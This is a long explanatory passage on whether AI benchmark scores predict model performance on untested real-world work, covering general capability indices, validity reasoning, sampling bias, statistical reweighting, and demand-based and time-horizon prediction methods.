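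Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers train for the most closely watched benchmarks. They compared nine recent benchmarks on which leading developers had reported results with ten on which they hadn't. Models' capability values were only 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the current rate, and the difference was not statistically significant. So the values don't seem to depend much on a few famous tests. But the less famous tests are also scored computer tasks, so the comparison can't show whether training has favoured such tasks as a class.

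A single capability number fails most clearly for models with particular strengths. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, where models identify the country shown in a picture. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. One number can't represent two models whose ranking reverses between benchmarks. The post *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* therefore fits four abilities instead of one, but it has results for only 6% of its combinations of test-takers and benchmarks, and it needs extra assumptions to reach a single answer.

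### From exam questions to agents

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a method for predicting how well models perform as agents from their scores on simpler tests. Earlier scaling laws predicted performance from training compute and worked only within one family of models. Ruan and colleagues instead used capability, which they could derive for any model from its public benchmark scores.

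They began with 77 models that had received no conversational training, and with standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A method called principal component analysis condenses many correlated scores into a few combined ones. The first component, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third programming. Ruan and colleagues then used all three in a formula much like Epoch's:

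predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + c))),

where the S values are a model's components, and the b values and c are fitted to the task in question.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" also used standard benchmark scores to predict how well instruction-tuned models would do on two collections of interactive agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. It set aside the top 10% of models on each (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and fitted a formula to the weaker models, which accurately predicted the performance of the stronger ones. Programming scores had a large weight in both cases, so the predictions depended on programming skill as well as general ability.

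This is evidence that scores on short questions help predict performance on multi-step tasks. Rankings carried over, and so did score levels, though only three predictions tested this. But the formula was fitted to weaker models' results on the same agent tasks and then extended to better models, so a researcher with no agent results could not have fitted it. Apollo Research later built on the idea, comparing six forecasting methods on data from 38 models. Some of them first predict a general capability measure and then convert it into a benchmark score, which also requires past results on the benchmark.

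### When the software around the model changes

Agents make it possible to test predictions under conditions that differ from those the predictions were based on. An agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that controls its tools, memory and repeated attempts. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) studied eight agent benchmarks with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The aim was to save money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks and predicting the full result from them.

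Ndzomga left out one agent at a time and predicted its result from the others. The best selection method for each benchmark gave an average rank correlation of 0.95 and an R² of 0.90. When he instead left out every agent that used a given scaffold, to test prediction on an unfamiliar scaffold, the rank correlation fell slightly to 0.92, but R² fell to 0.65. Random splits of the agents gave a rank correlation of 0.90 and an R² of 0.54. On Online Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark, the rank correlation under a new scaffold stayed above 0.90, but R² was negative, meaning that predicting the average score for every agent would have been more accurate.

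Ndzomga explains the difference by noting that some distortions, such as a scaffold that adds ten points to every agent's result, change scores without changing their order. He applies the same reasoning to benchmark tasks, which he calls "a convenience sample", and concludes that the resulting bias affects rankings less than scores. The argument fails if the distortion differs from model to model, as it does when one developer trains heavily on a kind of task and another doesn't.

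His experiment is also an easy test for rankings to pass. He predicts the score on a full benchmark from a selection of its tasks, so the selected tasks are part of the score being predicted. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, his recommended selection kept 39 of the 89 tasks. Seven of the eight benchmarks had only two scaffolds each, and a new scaffold changes how an agent works but not the kind of task it does.

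General capability also predicts little about the result on any single task. Ndzomga compared agents' results on pairs of individual tasks from the same benchmark, and the average correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.30. These correlations are low partly because a single pass or fail depends a lot on luck. The strong correlations appear only between averages over many tasks, just as a student's score on one exam predicts their score on another better than one answer predicts the next.

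### Which predictions the view supports

On the general-capability view, a clearly more capable model will probably do better on average at an untested kind of work if that work draws on the same ability as the benchmarks. The visual puzzles may not meet this condition. Epoch AI also cautions that a highly specialised model can get a low index score and still be very capable in its own field.

The models must also be far enough apart in general capability. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another. On the insurance benchmark in the first row of the table, a gap of 0.2 units would correspond to a difference of at most 15 percentage points, little more than the typical error in predicting one model's score. When two models are that close, the less capable one could easily score higher because of its particular strengths.

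Predicting the success rate on new work requires knowing the work's difficulty and slope, which data about the models' capability can't supply. The ECI score doesn't help, because Epoch AI says that absolute values on its scale mean nothing by themselves. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this kind of problem to temperature in degrees Celsius, where 2 degrees is warmer than 1 but not twice as hot. A model with an ECI score of 150 is more capable than one with 130, but neither score is a success rate.

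An operations manager could reasonably expect GPT-5 to propose better settlements than GPT-4o for the dispute between sales and production, because GPT-5 is 0.88 units ahead. The manager would still have no estimate of how often either model's settlements would hold.

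## The view that a score speaks only for tasks like those tested

General capability can predict how models rank on an untested kind of work only if that work draws on the same ability as the benchmarks. A more cautious reader doesn't assume that it does, so draws conclusions only about tasks like those in the test. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, defended this narrow reading on the organisation's podcast in May 2026.

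### What a GPQA score supports

Burnham's example is GPQA, the set of hard science questions. Experts tried one another's questions, so the designers know that physicists struggle with the chemistry ones. Burnham concludes from a high score that a model can answer other self-contained, graduate-level science questions, including ones that require a specialist. He leaves it to the listener to infer anything further, such as how much the model would help a working scientist or a biologist with a chemistry problem. He makes an exception for cases where a developer has cheated by training the model on the test questions.

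Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning it can measure little further progress. On the narrow reading, this is good evidence that the leading models can answer questions like GPQA's, but it leaves open whether they can choose a research topic or notice that an instrument is faulty.

Burnham interprets GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from many occupations, the same way. The model gets the documents it needs and returns a document, whereas an employee usually has to find out what is needed and from whom. A high score is therefore evidence that someone can hand such self-contained tasks to a model, but not that the model could do the whole job. Burnham compares this to programming, an example borrowed from Florian Brand, who worked on an Epoch report about GDPval. AI systems can fix many software bugs, which has changed how programmers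 spend their day but has not automated the profession.

Burnham also concedes that generalising a little further currently works, since coding agents are useful for many tasks that don't obviously resemble the benchmark tasks. He suspects that this is partly because AI companies train their models on many more kinds of task than outsiders see. If he is right, a user can't assume that a model will be as useful for a kind of work that the companies have neglected.

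### The assumptions behind a wider claim

Philosophers have a more formal version of the narrow reading. Freiesleben and Zezulka write it as

M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the inference that someone wants to draw. The scores and the assumptions together imply the inference, but the scores alone don't. In this approach, which comes from educational testing, validity is a property of an interpretation and not of the test itself. Nobody can say whether GPQA is valid until somebody says what they want to conclude from it.

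Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure has four steps: stating the intended conclusion, listing the assumptions it needs, looking for evidence for and against each assumption, and limiting the conclusion to what the evidence supports. If a laboratory wanted to conclude from a GPQA score that a model is good at chemistry research, the procedure would require the questions to capture the essential parts of the task and represent its full range, and the grading to reflect real success. The GPQA questions fail the first requirement because a research chemist also has to decide which questions are worth asking.

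A benchmark can grade answers badly even when its tasks look right. The ImageNet challenge counted an answer as correct if any of the model's five guesses matched the photograph's label. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model could get full marks by guessing miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan. It would get nothing for guessing two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, although all five are plausible for a picture of a dog in a street.

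The same procedure applies to conclusions from low scores, including those on a benchmark that every model fails. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams tried to predict how 15-year-olds were doing, using survey data on 4,242 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. These results would show that nobody can predict how a life will go only if the models were varied enough, the dataset large enough, and the survey complete enough. The survey was not complete. When researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, they found, for example, a girl whose grades were better than predicted because of a strong social network outside her immediate family, which the survey hadn't recorded. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that predictions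 from the data typically available will probably be poor.

For a broad ability such as reasoning, Freiesleben and Zezulka also ask for a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities. A general factor in benchmark scores doesn't meet this requirement, since it summarises the correlations between scores without explaining them. However, they present their conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so when a condition fails, the wider claim loses its support but may still be true.

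### How 445 benchmarks were made

Most benchmark designers provide little of this support. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445 and answered a standard set of questions about each.

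| What the benchmark's designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Drew at least some tasks at random | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore have a definition that experts widely accept. Without such a definition, a designer can't say which tasks belong to the target population, let alone draw a fair sample of them.

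Even in the 17.1%, the designers drew tasks at random only from a space that they had defined themselves, and this space can be small. In one of the review's examples, the designers took informal passages from a collection of scientific papers and asked models to rewrite them in academic prose. The random draw supports conclusions about passages in that collection, but not about writing in general.

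Many designers took at least some of their tasks from whatever datasets were at hand. (The paper's figures for how many are inconsistent, implying either 27.0% or 39.3%.) Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy for students, and a benchmark that reuses the exam keeps those numbers, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it does with larger ones.

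These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review, and it examined how designers built and justified their benchmarks, not how well the scores predicted anything. A badly documented benchmark may still predict well, as the strong correlations among benchmarks suggest, but its users have less reason to expect this before they check.

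### Why adding benchmarks need not help

Someone who believes in a general capability would answer that the flaws of individual benchmarks average out. This is true of errors that differ from one benchmark to the next, but not of errors that benchmarks share. Reusing data can spread the same errors, and Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reuse data from earlier ones.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out what a shared error does to a large sample. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity that holds for any sample, random or not:

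error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The error is the sample average minus the population average, and f is the fraction of the population in the sample. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, σ is the standard deviation of success, which is 0.5 when the true success rate is 50%. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a task being in the sample and the model being able to do it. The identity is the covariance formula for the poll at the swimming pool in another form. The covariance equals ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives Meng's expression.

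Suppose that the target population consists of a million tasks, that a model can do half of them, and that benchmarks contain 10,000. Then f is 1%. If ρ is 0.05, the error is

0.05 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25,

so the benchmarks show a success rate of about 75% instead of 50%. A score based on only four randomly drawn tasks would typically be off by the same amount, because its standard error is 0.5/√4, or 25 percentage points. In this sense, the 10,000 benchmark tasks carry as much information about the population as four random ones.

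A correlation of 0.05 here reflects a strong preference for tasks that the model can do, though it would be negligible in most research. With these values of f and the success rate, the correlation can't exceed about 0.1, which it reaches when the benchmarks contain only tasks that the model can do. At 0.05, they contain 7,500 of the 500,000 tasks that the model can do and 2,500 of the 500,000 that it can't, so a task is three times as likely to be in a benchmark if the model can do it.

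The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption that Meng chose to illustrate a point about surveys, and nobody has measured the correlation for AI benchmarks. It might be close to zero, or negative where designers have removed the tasks that models solve, and it would differ from model to model. Nobody can estimate it from benchmark results alone, just as the council couldn't judge its error from the answers at the pool.

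Election surveys are easier to check because officials eventually count the votes. Meng estimated that in the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between responding to a large survey and reporting support for Donald Trump was about −0.005. That is a tenth of the size assumed above, yet it would make the answers of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, no more accurate than those of a random sample of about 400. The usual formula would give a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the typical error would be 2.5 points.

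If designers add another 10,000 tasks chosen in the same way, the benchmarks will contain 3% of the tasks that the model can do and 1% of the others, and the score will still be 75%. In Meng's identity, the middle term falls from about 10 to 7, but the correlation rises from 0.05 to 0.07 and cancels the gain. If the new tasks were instead a random sample, pooling them with the old ones would lower the expected score to 62.5%, and using the new ones alone would lower it to 50%. This is why Meng advises giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests.

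The identity concerns a model's level of success. If the error is the same for two models, it doesn't change their ranking, so someone who believes in general capability could accept everything in Meng's paper and still trust benchmarks to rank models. Burnham avoids the problem differently, by taking the target population to be questions like GPQA's. If the designers included such questions without regard to whether models can answer them, the correlation is close to zero, but this justifies only a conclusion about such questions.

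### How similar is similar enough

Tom Adamczewski, a research engineer at Epoch AI, raised a difficulty with this view on the same podcast. He accepts that a model that does well on a benchmark can probably do very similar tasks, but asks what counts as very similar. He says people want to predict further than that, and being told to be careful doesn't help them judge how far they can go. He had expected progress on GPQA to affect the economy much more than it did.

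If similar tasks are defined as those on which a model succeeds equally often, the narrow reading is true by definition but useless, because nobody could recognise a similar task without testing the model on it. Defining similarity by a list of features, such as being self-contained, written in text and at graduate level, makes the narrow reading an empirical claim, which sometimes fails. For example, models scored lower on Recht's new ImageNet pictures, although his group had imitated the original test set. Burnham's assurance that a narrow conclusion won't go wrong, barring cheating, is therefore too strong when the conclusion is about how often a model succeeds.

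Other differences that look large matter little. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that on one of Epoch's programming benchmarks, AI systems do nearly as well in languages with little training data as in common ones. They have also improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret and that developers probably hadn't trained them on. Epoch is less sure what happens further from the training data, for instance on tasks that are hard to check. People can't tell from appearances alone which differences matter, so they have to change one feature at a time and measure the result, as in the comparison of programming languages.

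Users can't always wait for such experiments. A hospital deciding whether to use a model for discharge letters has to estimate how well it will perform, even if no benchmark includes them. If benchmark designers decline to extrapolate, the hospital will do it instead, probably knowing less about the benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that users of general-purpose models mostly care about particular applications, so tests of capability have to be informative about a wide range of tasks. The narrow reading is a sound rule for reporting test results, but it doesn't help the hospital decide whether to use the model.

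### Benchmarks built from tasks of direct interest

Burnham proposes extrapolating less by testing tasks that people already care about. One of his examples is MirrorCode, the programming benchmark in the comparison of languages, which Epoch AI developed with METR. The model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation and a working copy of the program, which it can run on any input. Its version has to reproduce the original's behaviour exactly.

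The programs range from small utilities to very large projects. In early experiments, AI systems could rebuild the roughly 16,000-line reference program for CommonMark, a standard for converting formatted text into web pages. Adamczewski guesses that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI, though he calls the figure extremely speculative. When he spoke in May 2026, the best systems couldn't yet finish programs of about 100,000 lines, but he thought they probably would with a larger computing budget.

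A company that wants to rebuild an old program in a new language can use MirrorCode's results with little extrapolation. Most programmers, however, don't start with a finished program that shows the right output for every input. They have to find out what the customer wants, and the customer may not know. MirrorCode covers software work where the correct outputs are already available, so a manager drawing conclusions about a whole programming job has to estimate how much of it is like that.

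FrontierMath: Open Problems goes further by using problems that, according to Epoch AI, mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but for which a program can check a proposed solution. Burnham points out that each solution would matter to some mathematician. If a model solves one of the problems, the result is valuable even if it doesn't predict how the model would do on others.

This removes the need for a wider inference only for someone who wants that particular problem solved. The benchmark also applies one of the usual filters, leaving out any problem whose solution a program can't check. Burnham calls the combined requirements "somewhat unnatural". Epoch AI also wants more than the answers. It selects problems that have a reasonable chance of requiring what people would recognise as new ideas, hoping to find out whether AI can produce them. One solution might show that a model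 had a new idea in mathematics, but expecting new ideas from it in biology or law would again require assumptions connecting those fields to mathematics.

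## The view that the bias can be corrected statistically

When a survey reaches too many older people, pollsters give each older respondent less weight and each younger one more, until the ages in the sample match those of the electorate. If the hospital knew how its discharge letters differed from the benchmark's tasks, it could try to correct the model's score in the same way.

The computer scientists Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl worked out when such corrections give the right answer, in a theory of what they call *transportability*. In one of their examples, a trial in Los Angeles has measured the effect of a treatment in every age group, and someone wants to know its average effect in New York, where people are older. If age is the only relevant difference between the cities, it is enough to take the Los Angeles result for each age group and weight it by that group's share of New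 Yorkers. For benchmarks, task types take the place of age groups:

target success = sum over task types z of (benchmark success on z) × (target share of z).

The formula holds under two conditions. The features that define the types must capture every difference that affects success, so that a model does equally well on a given type in the benchmark and in the target. Every type in the target must also appear in the benchmark, a condition called *overlap*.

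### A company with three types of work

Suppose 90% of a benchmark's tasks are well-specified digital tasks and 10% are messy ones, whose instructions leave out information the model has to find. A model succeeds at 90% of the well-specified tasks and 50% of the messy ones, so it scores 81% + 5% = 86%. A company wants to use the model for work that is 30% well-specified tasks, 40% messy tasks and 30% negotiation with suppliers, which the benchmark doesn't contain.

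The two measured types contribute 0.3 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 47 points. Negotiation could add from 0 to 30 points, so the model's success rate on the company's work lies between 47% and 77%. The company can therefore tell that the benchmark score of 86% is too high without testing the model on negotiation.

As with the survey at the pool, a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range. Only an assumption about negotiation can:

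| Assumption about the model's success at negotiation | Success on the company's work |
|---|---|
| None | 47% to 77% |
| No higher than on messy tasks | 47% to 62% |
| Between 20% and 50% | 53% to 62% |
| The same as its average on the rest of the company's work | 67% |

The last assumption is easy to make without noticing, because leaving negotiation out of the calculation and rescaling the other two shares to add up to 100% also gives 67%.

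The lower limit of 47% also assumes that "messy" means the same thing in the benchmark and at the company. The benchmark's messy tasks might involve badly organised files, while the company's involve clients who change their minds. If the model succeeds at only 25% of the company's messy tasks, the measured types contribute 37 points and the range becomes 37% to 67%.

This kind of correction can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model scores 5 points lower than the first on well-specified tasks and 10 points higher on messy ones. It scores 3.5 points lower on the benchmark but 2.5 points higher on the parts of the company's work that the benchmark covers. Either model could still be better overall, depending on how well each one negotiates.

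### Giving rare tasks more weight

*Importance weighting* does the same calculation task by task. Each benchmark task gets the weight

weight = share of its type in the target / share of its type in the benchmark.

In the example, each well-specified task gets a weight of 0.3/0.9, or one third, and each messy task gets 0.4/0.1, or 4. The weight for negotiation would be 0.3/0, which is undefined, so the method fails where the overlap condition fails. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, the model solves 162 of the 180 well-specified tasks and 10 of the 20 messy ones. The weighted total is 162/3 + 10 × 4 = 94, and dividing by 200 gives the same 47% as before.

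That figure now rests mostly on 20 tasks. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, gives the variance of such an estimate as

variance = sum over types of (target share)² × (variance of results within the type) / (number of tasks of the type).

For the company, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points, and the messy tasks account for 98% of the variance. If the benchmark had only two messy tasks, the standard error would be about 14 points, and one lucky success would raise the estimate by 20 points.

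Statisticians often describe this loss by an *effective sample size*, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 58, so the 200 tasks give roughly as precise an estimate as 58 equally weighted ones would. A common remedy is to cap the largest weights. This makes the estimate less variable but moves it back towards the uncorrected score. Capping the weight of messy tasks at 2 would raise the company's estimate for the covered part of its work from 67% to 74%.

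Choosing different tasks works better than reweighting if the designer knows the target in advance. According to a classical rule that Hait restates, the number of tasks of each type should be proportional to its target share times the standard deviation of its results, provided every task takes the same effort to write and grade. The company would want about 62 well-specified tasks and 138 messy ones, which would cut the standard error from 4.5 to 2.1 points. But messy tasks are usually harder to write and grade.

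A designer who doesn't know the users' targets could report success on each type separately and let users weight the types by their own shares. Hait calculates how much precision this flexibility loses in a simplified case where the types are equally common and the analyst builds a separate interval for each type and adds them up. With nine types, the resulting interval is at least three times as wide as one for a single mix fixed beforehand.

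### Predicting one code benchmark from another

In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) estimated the weights from the wording of the tasks, because real tasks don't come sorted into two or three types. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each programming prompt into a list of numbers, then fitted two statistical models that estimate how common such a prompt is in an existing benchmark and in a new one. The ratio of the two estimates gives the prompt's weight, which they capped at the 90th percentile. Averaging the old scores with these weights predicts the score on the new benchmark, so nobody has to write tests for it.

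Shi and colleagues tried this on four CodeLlama models, using each of two pools of problems to predict scores on the other. One pool was the 1,140 problems of BigCodeBench, and the other was 992 problems from HumanEval and the seven parts of EvoEval. Their predictions of CodeBLEU scores missed by 1.1 percentage points on average. CodeBLEU measures how closely a program resembles a reference solution, so a program can score well without working. They also predicted the share of problems a model solves on one attempt, but only for the smallest model, and missed by about 2 points whichever pool they predicted from.

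An error of 1.1 points is less impressive than it sounds, because the scores on the two pools were probably close to begin with. Ridge regression, one of the simpler methods, missed by 1.7 points on average. For each model, its errors in predicting each pool from the other were equal in size and opposite in sign, as would happen if it just used the average score on one pool as its prediction for the other. The elaborate weights therefore seem to have removed only about 0.6 points of error. Shi and colleagues also chose the cap after comparing errors on these same two pools, and with other caps some predictions missed by 5 points.

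The method was also fragile in other ways. Replacing its statistical model with a Gaussian mixture, a standard tool for estimating how common something is, raised the average error to about 30 points. With random subsets of 100 problems from each pool, individual errors reached 17 points.

Shi and colleagues describe the two pools as "largely consistent coding scenarios" and leave other programming languages and very different settings to future work. They formally assume overlap and expect that assumption to fail in such settings. The experiment shows that importance weighting can correct small differences between two sets of short programming problems, but it provides no evidence about task types that the old benchmark lacks.

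### Weighting scores by use

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, proposes a simpler correction that needs no statistical model of the prompts. Many benchmarks report a score for each subject or domain and then average these scores with equal weights. He would replace the equal weights with each domain's share of actual use:

deployment score = sum over domains of (share of use) × (score in the domain).

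Applied to benchmarks, the transport formula treats task types as the domains and actual use as the target, so it weights the score on each task type by that type's share of use. These shares could come from usage logs, which have biases of their own. A law firm using MMLU, an exam on academic subjects, would give more weight to the law questions and less to the astronomy questions.

Gans argues that equal weights usually make a model look too reliable. He pictures the space of tasks as a river and a model's knowledge as the pylons of a bridge across it. The planks between pylons sag more over longer spans. If half of the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But the long spans make up 80% of the bridge, so the average weighted by length is 6.8 metres. A benchmark that tests every span once reflects the 5-metre average, whereas a user whose tasks fall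 anywhere along the bridge encounters the 6.8-metre average.

In his mathematical model, the average squared error within a gap is proportional to the gap's length, so the user's error exceeds the benchmark's by a factor of

1 + (standard deviation of gap lengths / average gap length)².

The factor is 1.36 for the bridge and 2 if the model's knowledge is scattered completely at random. The choice of weights would also affect what developers work on. An extra pylon improves an equally weighted score by the same amount wherever it goes, but if the weights are based on use, a pylon in the middle of an 8-metre span improves the score 16 times as much as one in the middle of a 2-metre span.

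These results follow from the assumption that a model's errors are largest in the regions that take up most of the task space. Gans doesn't test this assumption against real benchmark scores, and it could be wrong for a particular product. Developers have good reason to train hardest on popular uses such as programming, and if they do, weighting by use would raise the score. Where no usage data exist, he suggests reporting how much a model's error rate varies across domains. If it varies a lot, the average may be misleading, but he acknowledges that working out the size of the error requires further assumptions.

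A more basic limit is that the deployment score's weights add up to 1 over the benchmark's own domains, so work outside them gets a weight of zero, however common it is in the logs. The formula would give the company in the example a score of 67%, with no sign that this figure ignores 30% of its work.

### Healthy weights and missing data

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found that effective sample size can fail badly as a warning of such gaps. It seems like a natural warning sign because weights become extreme when a sample matches its target badly. They studied a problem in which the prompts stay the same and the responses differ. A team has stored responses from one configuration of a language model and wants to know how good another configuration's responses would be. As a shortcut, the team can use importance weighting, which gives more weight to the stored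 responses that the other configuration would be more likely to produce.

Landesberg and Narayan's experiment used five configurations and 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 graded the responses in place of human experts. At first, a few responses had nearly all the weight, and the effective sample size was below 1% of the real one. After they smoothed the weights, it rose above 80%. But the weighted results still put pairs of configurations in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

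Smoothing had fixed the weights without adding any of the missing responses. Landesberg and Narayan defined a region of typical responses for each new configuration, which held 90% of what that configuration writes. For configurations that differed meaningfully from the original, only 19% to 49% of the stored responses fell in that region. They prove that this share limits the precision of any estimate of this kind. Leaving out a further factor that can only make matters worse, the limit is

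standard error ≥ σ × α / √(β × n),

where α is the region's share of the target, β is its share of the sample, n is the sample size and σ is the smallest standard deviation of the grades within the region.

The same arithmetic applies to task types. Messy tasks are 40% of the company's work and 10% of the 200-task benchmark. With σ at 0.5, the limit is 4.5 points. If only 1% of the benchmark were messy, the limit would be 14 points, and it grows without bound as that share approaches zero. Effective sample size wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. In a benchmark of only well-specified tasks, every task would get the same weight, so the effective sample size would be 100% even though 70% of the company's work was missing.

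Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting new data instead. Their preferred method has the new configuration generate its own responses, uses an AI judge to grade them cheaply, and corrects the judge with a small set of trusted grades. The method ordered 94% of pairs correctly on average. They also check the correction in each new setting by comparing a few trusted grades with the corrected judge's predictions. The correction passed for three configurations, but for one instructed to be unhelpful, the corrected judge overestimated quality by 0.31. In such a case, they either correct the judge again with new grades or decline to report a level.

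The company could check its own assumptions in the same way, by giving the model 50 of its messy tasks and grading the results by hand. If the true success rate were 25% instead of the predicted 50%, the test would almost certainly reveal the difference. A true rate of 45% would be hard to distinguish from 50%, because the standard error on 50 tasks is about 7 percentage points. For negotiation, a test like this would supply the missing measurement, if somebody could grade the negotiations.

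### Describing tasks by what they demand

Finer task types make it more plausible that the features capture everything relevant, but they also make overlap harder to achieve. Eighteen features with only two levels each produce 262,144 combinations, more than three times the number of tasks in all 43 agent benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, so most combinations would contain no tasks. A researcher can still make predictions for the empty combinations by fitting a curve, such as one where success falls steadily as a task demands more knowledge. Those predictions then depend on the shape of the curve where there are no data.

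ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", is the most developed attempt to do this. Lexin Zhou and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2026, after a first version in early 2025. It rates every task on 18 scales, which include logical reasoning, attention, comprehension, several fields of knowledge and the time the task would take a person. Experts wrote a rubric for each scale that describes what a task at each level requires, and a language model applies the rubrics to individual questions. The ratings require only a task's text, so researchers can rate tasks that nobody knows how to grade.

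To make predictions, the researchers first run an AI model on the rated questions and record how its success changes with the level of demand on each scale, which gives a profile of its abilities. They then fit a predictive model to these results and use it to estimate the AI model's chance of success on a new question from that question's ratings. This method treats an unfamiliar kind of task as a new combination of demands that the scales already cover.

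In a summary of the work, the ADeLe Team explains why it chose the scales in advance instead of extracting them from benchmark scores. An ability that nearly all models of a generation share, or nearly all lack, doesn't make their scores differ, so a factor analysis of those scores can't find it. If every model in the study can read English well, for example, the analysis won't find a reading factor, although difficult English could still make a model fail a task.

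The scales also show that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to its contents. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to measure with those that their questions demand. It found no match for nine of them, including the SAT and the LSAT, two American admission tests. A researcher who used the benchmarks' labels as task types would therefore probably miss the differences that matter.

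To measure accuracy, Zhou and colleagues predicted which questions each of 15 models would answer correctly. They report AUROC, the chance that the method gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Model | New questions from familiar tasks | Questions from unfamiliar tasks |
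|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Average of all 15 models | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Accuracy falls only slightly on tasks that the researchers left out when fitting the predictions. This is better evidence for prediction across tasks than a match between two pools of similar programming problems, because the ratings must carry information from one task to another. But the left-out tasks were much like the rest. The benchmarks in the ADeLe Team's comparison consist of exam questions, science and mathematics problems, medical calculations and questions about dates, all of which are written questions with answers that someone can mark. Predicting performance on a left-out benchmark therefore requires less extrapolation than predicting performance in a negotiation that lasts weeks.

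AUROC also measures only how well the method ranks questions by their chance of success. If the method overestimated that chance by 20 percentage points on every unfamiliar question, its AUROC would stay the same. The figures in the table therefore can't show whether the method predicts the success rate on a new task type, which is what the company needs.

The data are also thin for some demands. The ADeLe Team's curves are based on 3,286 questions for logical reasoning but only 343 for understanding other people. A prediction for the dispute between sales and production would depend heavily on the scale for understanding other people. It would also depend on a written description of the dispute, which leaves out much of what makes the dispute hard.

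### Time horizon and messiness

METR's time horizon describes tasks by a single feature, the time that skilled people need to complete them. For each model, METR fits a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's *time horizon* and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Suppose that a model has a horizon of two hours and b is 0.6. The curve then gives it a 65% chance on a task that takes people one hour and a 23% chance on one that takes them eight. The two hours refer to the people's working time and not to how long the model runs.

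The ADeLe Team points out that Volume, one of its 18 scales, is nearly the same as METR's measure. Volume is an estimate of how long a task would take a person, based on the task's description, whereas METR measured how long people took, in fields such as software engineering where this was feasible. The team found Volume very predictive but argues that several features together predict success better than any single one.

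In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR rated their longer tasks on 16 yes-or-no features of real work, such as whether a mistake is irreversible, whether the surroundings change while the agent works, and whether the agent has to seek out information. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has. Models did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict, by about 8 percentage points for each additional feature. The time a task takes a human therefore doesn't capture every difference that matters, and a company whose work is messier than METR's tasks should expect a lower success rate than METR's curve predicts for tasks of the same length.

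Kwa and colleagues also found that models had improved at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner tasks. This is encouraging for forecasts of progress, but even the messier tasks were fairly clean. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

The penalty of 8 points per feature can't continue into that range. A task with a score of 11 would have a success rate 64 points below that of an equally long task with a score of 3, so a model that completes 60% of the cleaner tasks would have a success rate of -4% on the messier ones. The penalty must shrink at some point, but METR had no tasks messy enough to show where.

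## The view that new samples should be drawn from paid work

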